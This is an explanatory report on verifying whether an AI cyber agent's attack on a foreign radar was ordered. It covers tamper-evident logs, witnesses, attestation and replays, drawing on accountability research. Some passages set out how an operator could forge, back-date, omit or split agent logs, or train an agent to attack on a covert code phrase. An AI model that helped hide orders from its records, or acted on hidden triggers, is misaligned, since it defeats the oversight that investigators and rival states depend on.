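In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published a partly overlapping design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Their signed mission plan for a rescue drone is one application of it. Every AI agent would have an entry in an independent registry linking it to a legal person, such as a company or a defence ministry. Software running alongside the agent, called the "legal interlock", would check each significant action against the agent's signed instructions. It would then allow the action, block it, or refer the decision to a responsible human or another authorized system.

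Each decision produces a record with the agent's identity, the version of the rule, the result, the time and a hash of the data that the agent sent or received. The parties can also keep an encrypted copy of the data and limit who may open it, much as aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings. The records remain after the agent is gone, even if it existed for only thirty seconds. Some kinds of attack could require both a commander and a legal officer to approve, through separate interlocks, before the weapon would work.

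The record of refusals would be the most useful feature for A. If the interlock had blocked two attempts to reach foreign addresses earlier that night, B could see that the limit was real and that A's software had enforced it both times. But A would then have to explain how the attempt at 03:12 got through.

The architecture's main protection against false records doesn't apply to A's case. When two organizations have an agreement, each runs its own interlock, and a mismatch between their records exposes cheating. B has no such agreement with A and did not consent to any action against its radar. Blycha and colleagues list actions "with no governed counterparty" among the risks they have yet to analyse, along with the risk that an interlock forges or suppresses its own records. They have no test results yet, though a simulation was running on a supercomputer when they published, and they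 plan a separate paper on defence.

### What armed forces record now

Altmann writes that armed forces already routinely record the attacks they carry out by remote control, and that his scheme would add only the hashes, the glass boxes and a way for inspectors to collect the results. Around 40 countries had armed drones when he wrote. The recordings are for internal use, however, and he did not know whether states would ever release them to show that they had kept the rules.

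Formal duties to record what military AI does are harder to find, but Australia has some of the clearest. According to Blycha and colleagues, its defence ministry requires a named Accountable Officer for every function that uses AI. The armed forces must document each delegation of authority and each transfer of accountability between these officers, and must be able to trace how an AI system's inputs led to its outputs. If A were Australia, it would therefore have records of who was accountable for the agent at 03:12. However, the rules serve Australia's own chain of command, and a rival would have to trust Australia's copy of the records.

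The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could meet this requirement without producing evidence that a foreign government could check. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. As of November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public sign of an update.

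An international duty to keep logs is not close either. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the 128 states could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. The Singapore broadcaster CNA attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

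An expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The November decision therefore does not require any state to log its AI systems' attacks. The group could still include such a requirement in its text, but states would have to agree separately to be bound by it. Altmann suggests a smaller step that needs no treaty. Two rivals would deposit their hashes with an intermediary they both trust and ask it to confirm a recording when a dispute arises.

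## Showing that a record has not been altered

The first premise of A's argument is that nobody has altered the record. Suppose A is lying. At 03:05, Officer 7 typed an order to disable B's radar. The agent obeyed at 03:12, and A now wants to replace that order with a harmless one before B sees the log. Cryptographers have studied this kind of fraud since about 1990 and can make it very difficult, but only if A gave something to an outsider before the fraud began.

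### A chain of hashes

In this version of the night, Officer 7 gave the agent eight orders:

| No. | Time | Order | Hash of the order | Chain code | Chain code after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:40 | Find and stop intruders on the logistics network | 437 | 429 | 429 |
| 2 | 02:41 | Scan and block on A's own networks only | 158 | 985 | 985 |
| 3 | 02:46 | Leave the fuel database running | 903 | 886 | 886 |
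| 4 | 02:55 | Report every ten minutes | 281 | 243 | 243 |
| 5 | 03:01 | Trace the intruder's address | 631 | 260 | 260 |
| 6 | 03:05 | Disable B's radar (forged version: "Keep tracing") | 562 (forged version: 218) | 614 | 766 |
| 7 | 03:18 | Stop all activity | 390 | 664 | 376 |
| 8 | 03:30 | Save all files for review | 541 | 781 | 853 |

The chain codes come from a hash chain, in which each new code depends on the one before it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the formula as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ). Cᵢ is the new code, H is the hash function, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, Xᵢ is the new entry, and ‖ means that the computer joins the previous code and the new entry end to end before hashing.

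The table uses a toy version of H that a reader can check with a calculator. It multiplies the previous chain code by 31 and the hash of the new order by 17, adds the results, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. For order 2, 429 × 31 + 158 × 17 = 15,985, so the code is 985.

When A forges order 6, the order's chain code changes from 614 to 766. The codes for orders 7 and 8 also change, although A did not touch those orders. Anyone who had kept the final code, 781, would notice that the log now ends in 853. With three-digit codes, A could soon find a harmless order that gave 781 again. A real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this in practice.

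A also signs the codes. The last code depends on every entry, so one signature on it covers the whole chain. If A signed 781 and later signed 853 for the same eight orders, B could show both signatures to other governments as proof that A had cheated.

### Combining the hashes in a tree

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that order 2 is in the log, B needs every entry after it as well, so that it can recalculate the codes up to the last. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The same toy function gives:

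| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Root (all eight orders) | 251 |
| Halves | 313, 444 |
| Pairs | 233, 770, 115, 287 |
| Single orders | 437, 158, 903, 281, 631, 562, 390, 541 |

Suppose B holds only the root, 251, and A wants to show that order 2, which confined the agent to A's own networks, is in the log. A gives B the order and three codes: 437, 770 and 444. B hashes the order and gets 158. It combines 437 with 158 to get 233, then 233 with 770 to get 313, and then 313 with 444 to get 251. This matches the root, so the order is in the log. This method is called an inclusion proof, and it lets B check the order without seeing the other seven.

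A can also prove that a later log extends an earlier one. At 03:00 the log had four orders, and its root was 313. If B kept that code, A only has to send it 444. B combines the two codes, gets 251, the later log's root, and knows that the first four orders are the same in both logs. When the earlier log is not exactly half of the later one, the proof needs a few more codes.

Doubling the length of a log adds only one level to the tree, so proofs for long logs are much shorter than in a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on 80 million events, made by replaying four million from their department's servers twenty times. The proof for an event picked at random took about 3,100 bytes. A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. Proofs that one log extended another took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes.

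The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one core of an ordinary processor, signing each event separately. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and the rate rose to 10,500 when the signing was done elsewhere. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events in memory, but only 32 for events scattered across the disk. Officers will never type orders nearly this fast, so A could hardly claim that keeping such a log would take too much computing power.

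Crosby and Wallach argue that the codes are useless unless somebody checks them. A log owner who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular code can change the entries it covers undetected.

### Proving that an order is absent

A would most like to show B that the log contains no order permitting an attack on the radar. If the tree is arranged by time, B would have to read every order to be sure. But A could keep a second tree listing every network address that its orders permit, sorted by number. Suppose the addresses are 12, 19, 23, 31, 48, 57, 64 and 80, and the radar's is 52. A gives B inclusion proofs for 48 and 57. Their paths to the root show that they are fifth and sixth in the list, with nothing between them, so the list does not contain 52.

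This works only if the list is sorted. Otherwise, A could hide 52 between 12 and 19, and 48 and 57 would still be neighbours, so somebody has to check the order of the whole list. Alternatively, the design can give each possible address one fixed place in the tree, and A can show that the radar's place is empty.

*Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* finds that a tree arranged by time gives short proofs that the log has only grown but long proofs that an entry is absent, while a tree arranged by key, such as an address, does the reverse. The paper offers a structure that keeps both proofs short but requires more work for each new entry.

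In another method from Crosby and Wallach, A's software would flag every order that permits commands to foreign networks. A pair would carry the flag if either of its members did, and so on up to the root. If the root had no flag, B would know that no order in the log had one. B would still have to trust that the software had flagged the orders correctly, because A could leave the flag off order 6.

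### Getting a checkpoint out of A's hands

A holds its own signing keys, so it can still replace order 6, recalculate the codes and sign the result. A long log does little to prevent this. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could add 38,000 events a second when other machines did the rest of the work. At that rate, it could have rebuilt its whole log of 80 million events in about 35 minutes.

The forgery fails if an outsider already holds a checkpoint, which is a hash of the whole log at one moment. In a Merkle tree, the checkpoint is the root. If A had sent the root, 251, to a neutral government at 03:31, it could not later produce a log with a forged order 6 and the same root.

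The idea comes from work on dating documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, began with the laboratory notebook, whose bound and numbered pages make it hard to insert an invention later. For digital files, which have no such pages, they proposed that the owner send a hash of the document, but not the document itself, to a time-stamping service. The service would add the date and time, sign the result and send it back.

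A dishonest service could still help a friend by signing a false date. Haber and Stornetta's first remedy was to link the certificates, so that each contained data from the one before. To back-date a document, the service would then have to insert it into a sequence that other customers already held. But the service could invent a chain of false customers long enough to wear out anyone who tried to check it.

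Their second remedy removes the central service and uses the document's hash to determine who must sign, so A could not pick its allies directly. Suppose half of all possible signers would lie for A, and each document needs *k* signatures. A would have to try about 2*ᵏ* slightly different versions of its document before the hash selected only liars. With 20 signers, that is about a million attempts, which a computer can make almost at once. With 80 signers, it would take about 38 million years at a billion attempts a second.

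Publishing the hash is simpler. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) has photographs of Haber with the company's current hash in *The New York Times*. A government that wanted to change the printed hash would have to replace every copy of the newspaper.

A time-stamp shows only that a document is at least as old as the stamp. This would help A most with order 2. If an outsider received the hash at 03:00, B can be sure that A did not invent the limit after the attack. The order might have been written months earlier, but that would not hurt A's case.

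*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, adapts the idea for private logs. The owner keeps the entries and sends only signed checkpoints to outsiders, called witnesses. The owner declares in advance the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a witness will notice if one is missing. Each checkpoint also reveals how many entries the log has. A cyber command might not want B to know how many orders it gives, but it could add dummy entries to hide the number.

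A could even send its checkpoints to B. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes how services that distrust one another can link their logs into a common history. If A and B did this, B would not need to rely on a neutral party, because it would already have A's checkpoint in its own files. B could not forge a checkpoint, because A signs them.

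### If the cryptography weakens

A dispute between states can last for decades, and these methods work only while their hashes and signatures remain secure. AI has begun to find weaknesses in both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that is still a candidate for standardization. The company's model cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The company also found small improvements in attacks on SHA-1, the old hash function that Crosby and Wallach's prototype used.

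Stronger schemes are not in immediate danger. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports a newer AI discovery, a way for a quantum computer to attack the signature standard ML-DSA. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no machine could ever perform. A panel of cryptographers advised organizations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not break them all.

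Breaking a hash function casts doubt on every time-stamp that relied on it, including those made before the break. Haber and Stornetta propose that the owner stamp each old certificate with a new method while the old one is still secure. A would have to keep doing this for as long as it might need the record.

### Showing different logs to different people

Depositing checkpoints does not help if A can deposit two sets. Suppose A's agent obeys only orders that appear in a log. To hide the radar order from B, A would need to give the agent and its own inspectors a version of the log with the order, and give B a version without it. At 04:00 the genuine version has the root 251. The forged version has the root 355, because the forged order changes the code for the second half of the tree from 444 to 156.

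Both versions extend the 03:00 checkpoint, 313. If A gives 251 to its inspectors and 355 to B, the inspectors and B will each find that the log has grown properly. They will discover the fraud only if they compare their numbers.

Public logs of web certificates have the same problem. A web certificate is a signed file that helps a browser tell a genuine site, such as a bank's, from an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system that records certificates in public logs, so that anyone can look for suspect certificates and audit the logs. But a dishonest log operator could show a false certificate to its victim and hide it from everybody else.

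Witnesses can prevent this by signing checkpoints. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with those the witness signed before. A witness that had signed 251 would refuse to sign 355 for the same log. A single honest witness can therefore show that a log has only grown, but it takes several to show that everyone is seeing the same log.

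The more signatures B requires, the harder it is for A to get two conflicting versions of the record accepted. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and B accepts any checkpoint with seven signatures. A could send one version to seven witnesses and the other version to another seven, and all 14 could sign in good faith. If B requires ten signatures, any two groups of ten must share at least five witnesses, so A would need at least five to break the rules by signing both versions.

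The witnesses also have to be independent. A network described by transparency.dev had 15 witness devices with custodians, but a single team was responsible for the network's reputation. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a similar flaw in a program that was supposed to require evidence from several logs. The program did not check that the evidence came from separate authorities, so one compromised log could meet the whole requirement. B would make the same mistake if it counted ten signatures from A's allies as ten independent opinions.

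### Stolen keys and shared keys

An honest A has a different worry, that a thief will steal its keys and plant a false order in last night's log. Forward security guards against this by changing the key after every entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a scheme that works as follows:

1. The logging machine creates a first secret key and sends a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere.
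2. It uses the key to calculate a code that authenticates the first entry.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one, then erases the old key.
4. It repeats the last two steps for every entry.

A thief who broke in at 03:20, after order 7, would find only the key for order 8. Nobody can reverse a hash, so the thief could not work out the key for order 6 and forge that entry. The thief could delete old entries, but the trusted machine would detect the gap. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion altogether requires something physical, such as a paper printout.

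The scheme does not protect anything the machine writes after the break-in. Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey stresses that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The scheme also does little to reassure B about A itself, because A could keep a copy of the first key and calculate all the others from it. Even if a neutral party created the first key, A's machine would still need to receive it.

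Another safeguard is to split the signing key among several holders, so that no one can sign alone. In the RSA example at the start of this report, the secret key was 7 and the signature on the hash 5 was 14. Suppose one person holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to 7. The first raises 5 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 26. The second raises 5 to the 4th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. Multiplying the two remainders gives 806, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 14. This is the same signature the whole key produces, and neither holder has revealed their share to the other. In more elaborate schemes, any three of five holders can sign, for example, so one absence does not stop the work.

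Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, the documentation for a tool that logs AI agents, recommends spreading this authority over several places that the owner controls. That protects the owner if one machine is compromised, but it would not convince B, because A's government could order all its own key holders to sign. Somebody outside A's control would have to hold at least one essential share, and A might be reluctant to give a foreigner the power to block entries in its military log.

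### Back-dating an order between hourly checkpoints

Suppose A has promised to deposit a checkpoint with a neutral government every hour. The 03:00 checkpoint is 313 and covers orders 1 to 4. After the attack, A considers two ways of altering its record in its own favor.

A first tries to add a ban on attacking foreign networks, dated before the attack, by replacing order 4 at 02:55. The new order's hash is 655. This changes the hash for orders 3 and 4 from 770 to 128, and the hash for the first half of the tree from 313 to 399. The neutral government still has 313, so A would be caught.

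Forging order 6 is much easier:

| Time | Event | Checkpoints the neutral government holds |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | A deposits a checkpoint | 313 |
| 03:05 | Officer 7 types "Disable B's radar" | 313 |
| 03:12 | The agent disables the radar | 313 |
| 03:40 | A changes order 6 to "Keep tracing" and recalculates the tree | 313 |
| 04:00 | A deposits the root of the forged log | 313, 355 |

When B examines the log the next day, every test succeeds. The signatures are valid, the log matches both checkpoints, and the second checkpoint extends the first. Extra witnesses would not have exposed the forgery, because A would have shown them the same forged version at 04:00.

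Mih calculates the time available for back-dating as the interval between checkpoints plus the delay before a witness confirms them. With hourly checkpoints and a two-minute delay, A has up to 62 minutes to change, delete or invent an order. B should therefore treat all entries after the last witnessed checkpoint before the attack as A's unsupported claims, including those from the 12 minutes that matter most on this night.

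If checkpoints were made every minute and confirmed almost instantly, order 6 would be fixed by about 03:06, six minutes before the attack. A could also program its gateway to hold any command to a foreign network until witnesses had signed a checkpoint covering the agent's orders. This would close the gap completely if the gateway worked as A claimed, but it would slow the agent and might stop it if the witnesses were unreachable.

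However short the interval between checkpoints, A could still write a false entry at the start. Haber and Stornetta observed that time-stamping is most convincing for documents that nobody would have known to falsify until much later. A's log would be such a document if the agent's attack surprised everyone, because nobody would have had a reason to lie at 03:05. But a government that planned the attack would know in advance which order to disguise. Frequent checkpoints are therefore much better evidence against an improvised cover-up than against a planned one.

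With prompt checkpoints and independent witnesses, A can establish integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since the witnesses fixed them. Mih states that this does not make the entries true, or show that the owner put every record into the log and kept no other log. If Officer 7 had ordered the attack by telephone, there would be no entry for A to alter, and the log would still pass every test in this section.

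## Showing that no order was left out

To rule out an unrecorded order, such as a telephone call to Officer 7, A has to show that the record covers every channel through which an order could reach the agent. This is the second premise of A's argument and the hardest step, because A has to prove that no unrecorded channel exists.

The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* explains that a missing entry can be evidence in court that something did not happen, if the record would normally include such events. For example, the lack of a receipt for a shop's item can help to show that an employee took it without ringing up the sale, and the lack of tax returns from someone for six years can help to show that the person did not file any. The US federal rule, in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, applies to records that an organization keeps as a regular practice, and lets the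 other side object that the organization made them in an untrustworthy way.

A's log might count as a regular practice, but B would object that A keeps it. In the tax example, the tax office keeps the file, and a gap in it counts against the taxpayer. A is relying on a gap in its own log, like a taxpayer who uses their own files to prove that no tax demand ever arrived.

### Two nights with the same records

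*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* formalizes this difficulty in a proof. In its model, an audited party, such as an AI agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own records. It may leave events out but never invents them. Independent writers may also keep records, which are accurate and which the audited party cannot change. An auditor reads the records and uses a rule to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is "sound" if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

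By the paper's lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories would leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them. The verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them.

A's claim fits this model if A words it as "every instruction the agent received before 03:12 excluded B's radar". Here are two versions of the night:

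| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | Officer 7 tells the agent to find and stop intruders | The same |
| 02:41 | Officer 7 limits it to A's own networks | The same |
| 03:05 | Nothing happens | After a call from a colonel, Officer 7 plugs a laptop into the agent's server and types "Disable B's radar" |
| 03:12 | The agent disables the radar | The same |
| A's log | No order to attack; all signatures valid | Identical |
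| A's claim | True | False |

The first of the paper's three corollaries is that if a forbidden action could always have taken place without changing any independent record, no sound rule can find the claim supported. For A, the forbidden action is typing the order into the laptop. The second is that if only the audited party recorded a person's approval, no sound rule can find that the person gave it. The limit at 02:41 is open to similar doubt, because only A's systems recorded that Officer 7 set it.

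According to the third corollary, signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by outsiders cannot make up for missing coverage. The order typed into the laptop changes none of the entries in the log, so every code still matches. The model leaves out the possibility that a state invents entries, which would only make B's task harder. B may still think one version of the night more likely than the other, but its reasons must come from outside A's log.

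### When a missing permission helps the accused

In the paper's invented office case, a missing permission counts against the firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant for every external email with an attachment, and a separate authorization server records the grants. The agent sends one such email to a press address. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server's log has no grant for it, which contradicts the claim that every such email met the policy.

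This verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the relevant period. The firm lost an hour of that log in a storage migration, and the paper's verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable" because a grant might have existed and been lost.

A wants to show that it gave no permission, but A itself writes the log that would record one. To escape blame, A only has to leave an order out of that log, whereas the firm would have to forge a grant in a log that another team controls.

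Independent record-keeping is also harder for a state to arrange than for a firm. In the firm, the IT and identity teams write the independent records, which is reasonable if the question is whether the agent's team broke the rules. But A's cyber command, intelligence service and communications ministry all answer to the same government. If B suspects that government, matching records from all three give B little more assurance than a record from one.

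### What a second record adds

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HEARSAY*, measured how much difference an independent record makes for coding agents. In these agents, software called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record of what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined had a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework's own software wrote.

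The researchers then ran five harnesses with models from three companies on 14 programming tasks, for a total of 364 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs.

In one test, a harness was set up to write false records and protect them with a hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

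In another test, they changed one item in each of 115 records, by removing it, rewriting it or adding something false. They then asked three AI models and a panel of 20 people whether each record had been altered. Three people read each record, and the majority decided:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
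| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it tended to flag any record. Omissions, which matter most for A's log, were especially hard to spot. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records. Neither could tell the two kinds apart. Newer models may be better at spotting clumsy edits, but if a log reads naturally without the missing order, no reader can detect the omission from the text alone.

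The widely used harness SWE-agent left some of the model's requests out of its records without being instructed to. When the model requested several tools in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Requests were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. An honest A could also hand over an incomplete log without knowing it.

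The researchers found these gaps because they had kept a second record, called a ledger. A separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It found 109 of 115 alterations in one test. In a stricter test, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules beforehand, it found 64 of 66, including 29 of 30 omissions. In that test's 84 unaltered records, it flagged only SWE-agent's genuine gaps.

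These results would not carry over fully to A's log, because the researchers removed replies, tool requests and tool results, but not the user's instructions. The ledger would contain a typed order, because it logs every request to the model. But the check for false additions skips prompts, and it missed one false passage that the researchers had put in a prompt. B would need a version of the check that also compared instructions.

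The experiment also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest, and A would be running it on the night of the attack. Dai and colleagues found one outside check on the operator, which is the model provider's own copy of every call. They retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. If A rented its model from a foreign company, that company would hold an independent record of everything the model was told. But a cyber command would probably run the model on its own machines, in which case no outside copy would exist.

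### Ways around the log

If A wanted to order the attack without leaving evidence in its log, it would have at least four routes:

| Route | Example | What A's log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A colonel tells Officer 7 to "forget" the usual limit on foreign addresses | A task with no limit, which looks like carelessness |
| Prior arrangement | In January, engineers train the agent to treat "Leave the fuel database running" as an order to disable the radar | A harmless instruction |
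| Unregistered console | Officer 7 types the order on a laptop that is not connected to the log | Nothing |
| Proxy | A contractor, posing as a hacker, plants the order in a file that the agent will read | A file from an unknown sender |

Several measures would make these routes harder to use, but each leaves at least one of them open.

### Gateways and locks

One measure is to route every instruction through a gateway that A's officers do not control. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose something similar for groups of AI agents, assuming that "the record is produced by the suspects". Separate software would monitor five things that agents can hardly avoid doing: calling the model, using tools, exchanging messages, writing to memory and delegating tasks. Writes to memory matter because an officer could leave an order in the agent's notes weeks before the agent acts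 on it.

The watching software numbers the entries on each channel. If B receives entries 1 to 5 and then entry 7, it knows that entry 6 is missing. This works only if A cannot assign the numbers itself, because otherwise it could delete entry 6 and renumber the rest.

An order on a channel that nobody watches leaves no gap in the numbering. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish a signed list, before the system starts, of the channels it watches and any others it knows of but does not watch. An investigator could then tell a record that the operator never promised from one that has gone missing. A could make a narrower claim, such as "no order reached the agent through these six channels", which B might be able to check.

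The laptop would not be on A's list. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues closed off such routes by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded. But their test system was small, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. A would have to do the same for a working cyber command and let somebody else confirm it. HANSARD is still a design, and its overhead in a busy system is unknown.

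A lock goes further than a gateway by refusing any command that is not in the log. *Auditable Claims* recommends that the firm's mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, and the drones in Gubrud and Altmann's proposal need their officers' physical keys to operate. A could use an input lock to stop any unlogged instruction from reaching its agent, or an output lock to block the agent's commands to foreign networks unless the log contained an approval.

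The output lock would prevent more attacks, but after an attack it could weaken A's defence, because B would ask whether an order had got past both the lock and A's other controls. The input lock fits A's account better, because an agent that had received only logged instructions could still have chosen the radar as a target on its own. This lock would have to cover every file the agent reads as well as every typed order. Even then, it would let through the instruction "Leave the fuel database running", and it could not detect the colonel's conversation with Officer 7.

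Private conversations are a problem for any system of this kind. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a network in which each computer logs its messages and the others audit the log. The system can expose only faults that affect an honest computer. If one dishonest computer sends an incriminating message to another, and the second hides it but otherwise behaves normally, the rest cannot learn of the fault from that message. The colonel and Officer 7 could hide an order between them in the same way.

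Haeberlen and colleagues add that a fault no honest computer can observe has little practical importance, because the dishonest computers seem to the honest ones to be behaving correctly. That is reasonable for a shared file system, but it does not help B. B could see that the radar had been attacked, but it wants to know about a conversation behind the attack, which it could not observe.

### Evidence that the accused state cannot edit

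B's own logs, which A doesn't control, show the command that reached the radar at 03:12 and any earlier connections from A. B may also be able to recover evidence from the attack itself. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining crashed drones to find out whether a state has used autonomous weapons. A drone may contain flight logs, images and video. If it seems to have no way of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it acted on its own, but it doesn't show what instructions its owner gave it before take-off.

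Any software that A's agent left on B's computers would be B's equivalent of a crashed drone. If B found a target list that was dated a week before the attack and included the radar, A's denial would no longer be believable. If B found only an instruction to trace an intruder, the denial would be more believable. But Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and software can also delete itself.

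B's logs cannot reveal a conversation or an extra console inside A. If A had attacked through a proxy's computers, the logs would show only the proxy's address. Other governments might also distrust B's logs, since B could have altered them to blame A.

Intercepted communications are one of the few sources that could capture speech. Kallenborn notes that states may pick up orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons. A does not know which lines B can hear, so it cannot easily write a log that agrees with B's recordings. One intercepted order would refute A's denial, but the absence of an intercept would be much weaker evidence that no order was given, unless B monitored A's officers so closely that it would probably have heard one. Courts place a similar condition on a missing receipt.

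An intercept could also support A's denial. If B recorded A's duty officer at 03:14 asking in alarm who had touched the radar, that would be hard to reconcile with a planned attack, unless A guessed that B was listening and staged the call. B would still miss a conversation in a closed room or a plan that A made months earlier. B might also refuse to show an intercept to other governments, because that could reveal how it listens.

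### Inspectors and witnesses

Inspectors could look for consoles and cables that A left off its list. Under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, states would register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, so an inspector who found an unregistered console would have caught A breaking the rules. But finding none would show only that there were none in the rooms A had opened, and those rooms would probably not include a proxy's office.

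Altmann writes that hashes would ensure that the information inspectors receive is "correct and complete". This is true only of data that the recorder has sealed. A state could not later cut ten seconds from a sealed video, but hashes would not reveal an order that never reached the recorder, because that order would have no hash.

Orders may also exist only in people's memories. PBS (2004) reported the findings of Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion. The search was particularly difficult because Saddam Hussein's government had avoided written records and had long experience of evading United Nations inspectors. Saddam had no formal written plan to revive the weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but his lieutenants knew from their long association with him and from his occasional firm remarks that he wanted to. Duelfer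 concluded that Iraq had not held militarily significant amounts of the weapons between the 1991 and 2003 wars. When a government keeps few written records, its guilt is hard to prove, but it also has little evidence to offer against a false accusation.

Witnesses can fill some of these gaps. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations, and Altmann suggests collecting information from witnesses. Witnesses are most useful when many people know about an order. A bombing raid involves pilots, ground crews and planners, but an attack by an AI agent might involve only the colonel and Officer 7, who both have reason to stay silent. Training the agent in advance to attack the radar would probably involve more people, such as engineers and testers, so inspectors might learn more by interviewing them.

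### Running the log again

A could also check for a missing order without listing every channel. It could return the agent to its state at 02:40, feed it everything in the log and see whether it attacks the radar again. Sardianos and colleagues propose such replays to find out which event caused a harm. The system would save the model's version, its random settings and every response from its tools. Investigators would then rerun the events many times, leaving out one at a time.

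A could use the same method to test whether its log is complete. If the agent attacked the radar in 30 of 100 reruns, the logged instructions would be enough to explain the attack, and B would have less reason to suspect a hidden order. If it never attacked in 1,000 reruns, B might suspect that an instruction was missing, although a rare fault could also have caused the original attack.

Replays could expose a code phrase. If the attacks stopped whenever investigators removed the instruction "Leave the fuel database running", B would have reason to suspect that it was a coded order. But if A had trained the agent to attack whenever tension rose, no single instruction would stand out as the cause, and the replays would seem to support A's claim that it did not order the attack.

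Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap in their design is the question of when a replay is valid. They also say that failing to find a cause should never count as exoneration. Even a valid replay has to use the agent that was running at 03:12, and B has only A's word for which agent that was.

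## Attesting which AI system ran and what it was told

The fourth premise of A's argument is that A did not build or train the system to attack without an order. To test this, B has to find out which agent was running at 03:12 and what it had been trained to do. Hardware and cryptography can provide good evidence about which agent ran, but evidence about its training is much weaker.

A's permission entry named Agent 3, version 5.1, and gave a hash of its software, but A could have typed that hash into the log while running something else. In attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement about which software the computer is running, so the statement doesn't depend on what A typed.

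### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software as it loads. The combined hash is the "measurement".
3. B, or a neutral witness, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
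5. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the number and compares the measurement with the one it expected.

The toy hash chain used for A's log also shows how one measurement can cover several files. Suppose the hash is 112 for the machine's start-up code, 305 for the agent's program, and 275 for the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). The chain codes are then 904, 209 and 154. If A loaded weights with the hash 276 instead, the last code would be 171, and B would know that a different model had run. The random number stops A from reusing an old report.

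Intel and AMD both sell server processors that produce signed attestation reports. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that each AMD chip signs reports with its own key, and that a chain of certificates links the key to AMD. Intel's reports can be traced to Intel in a similar way.

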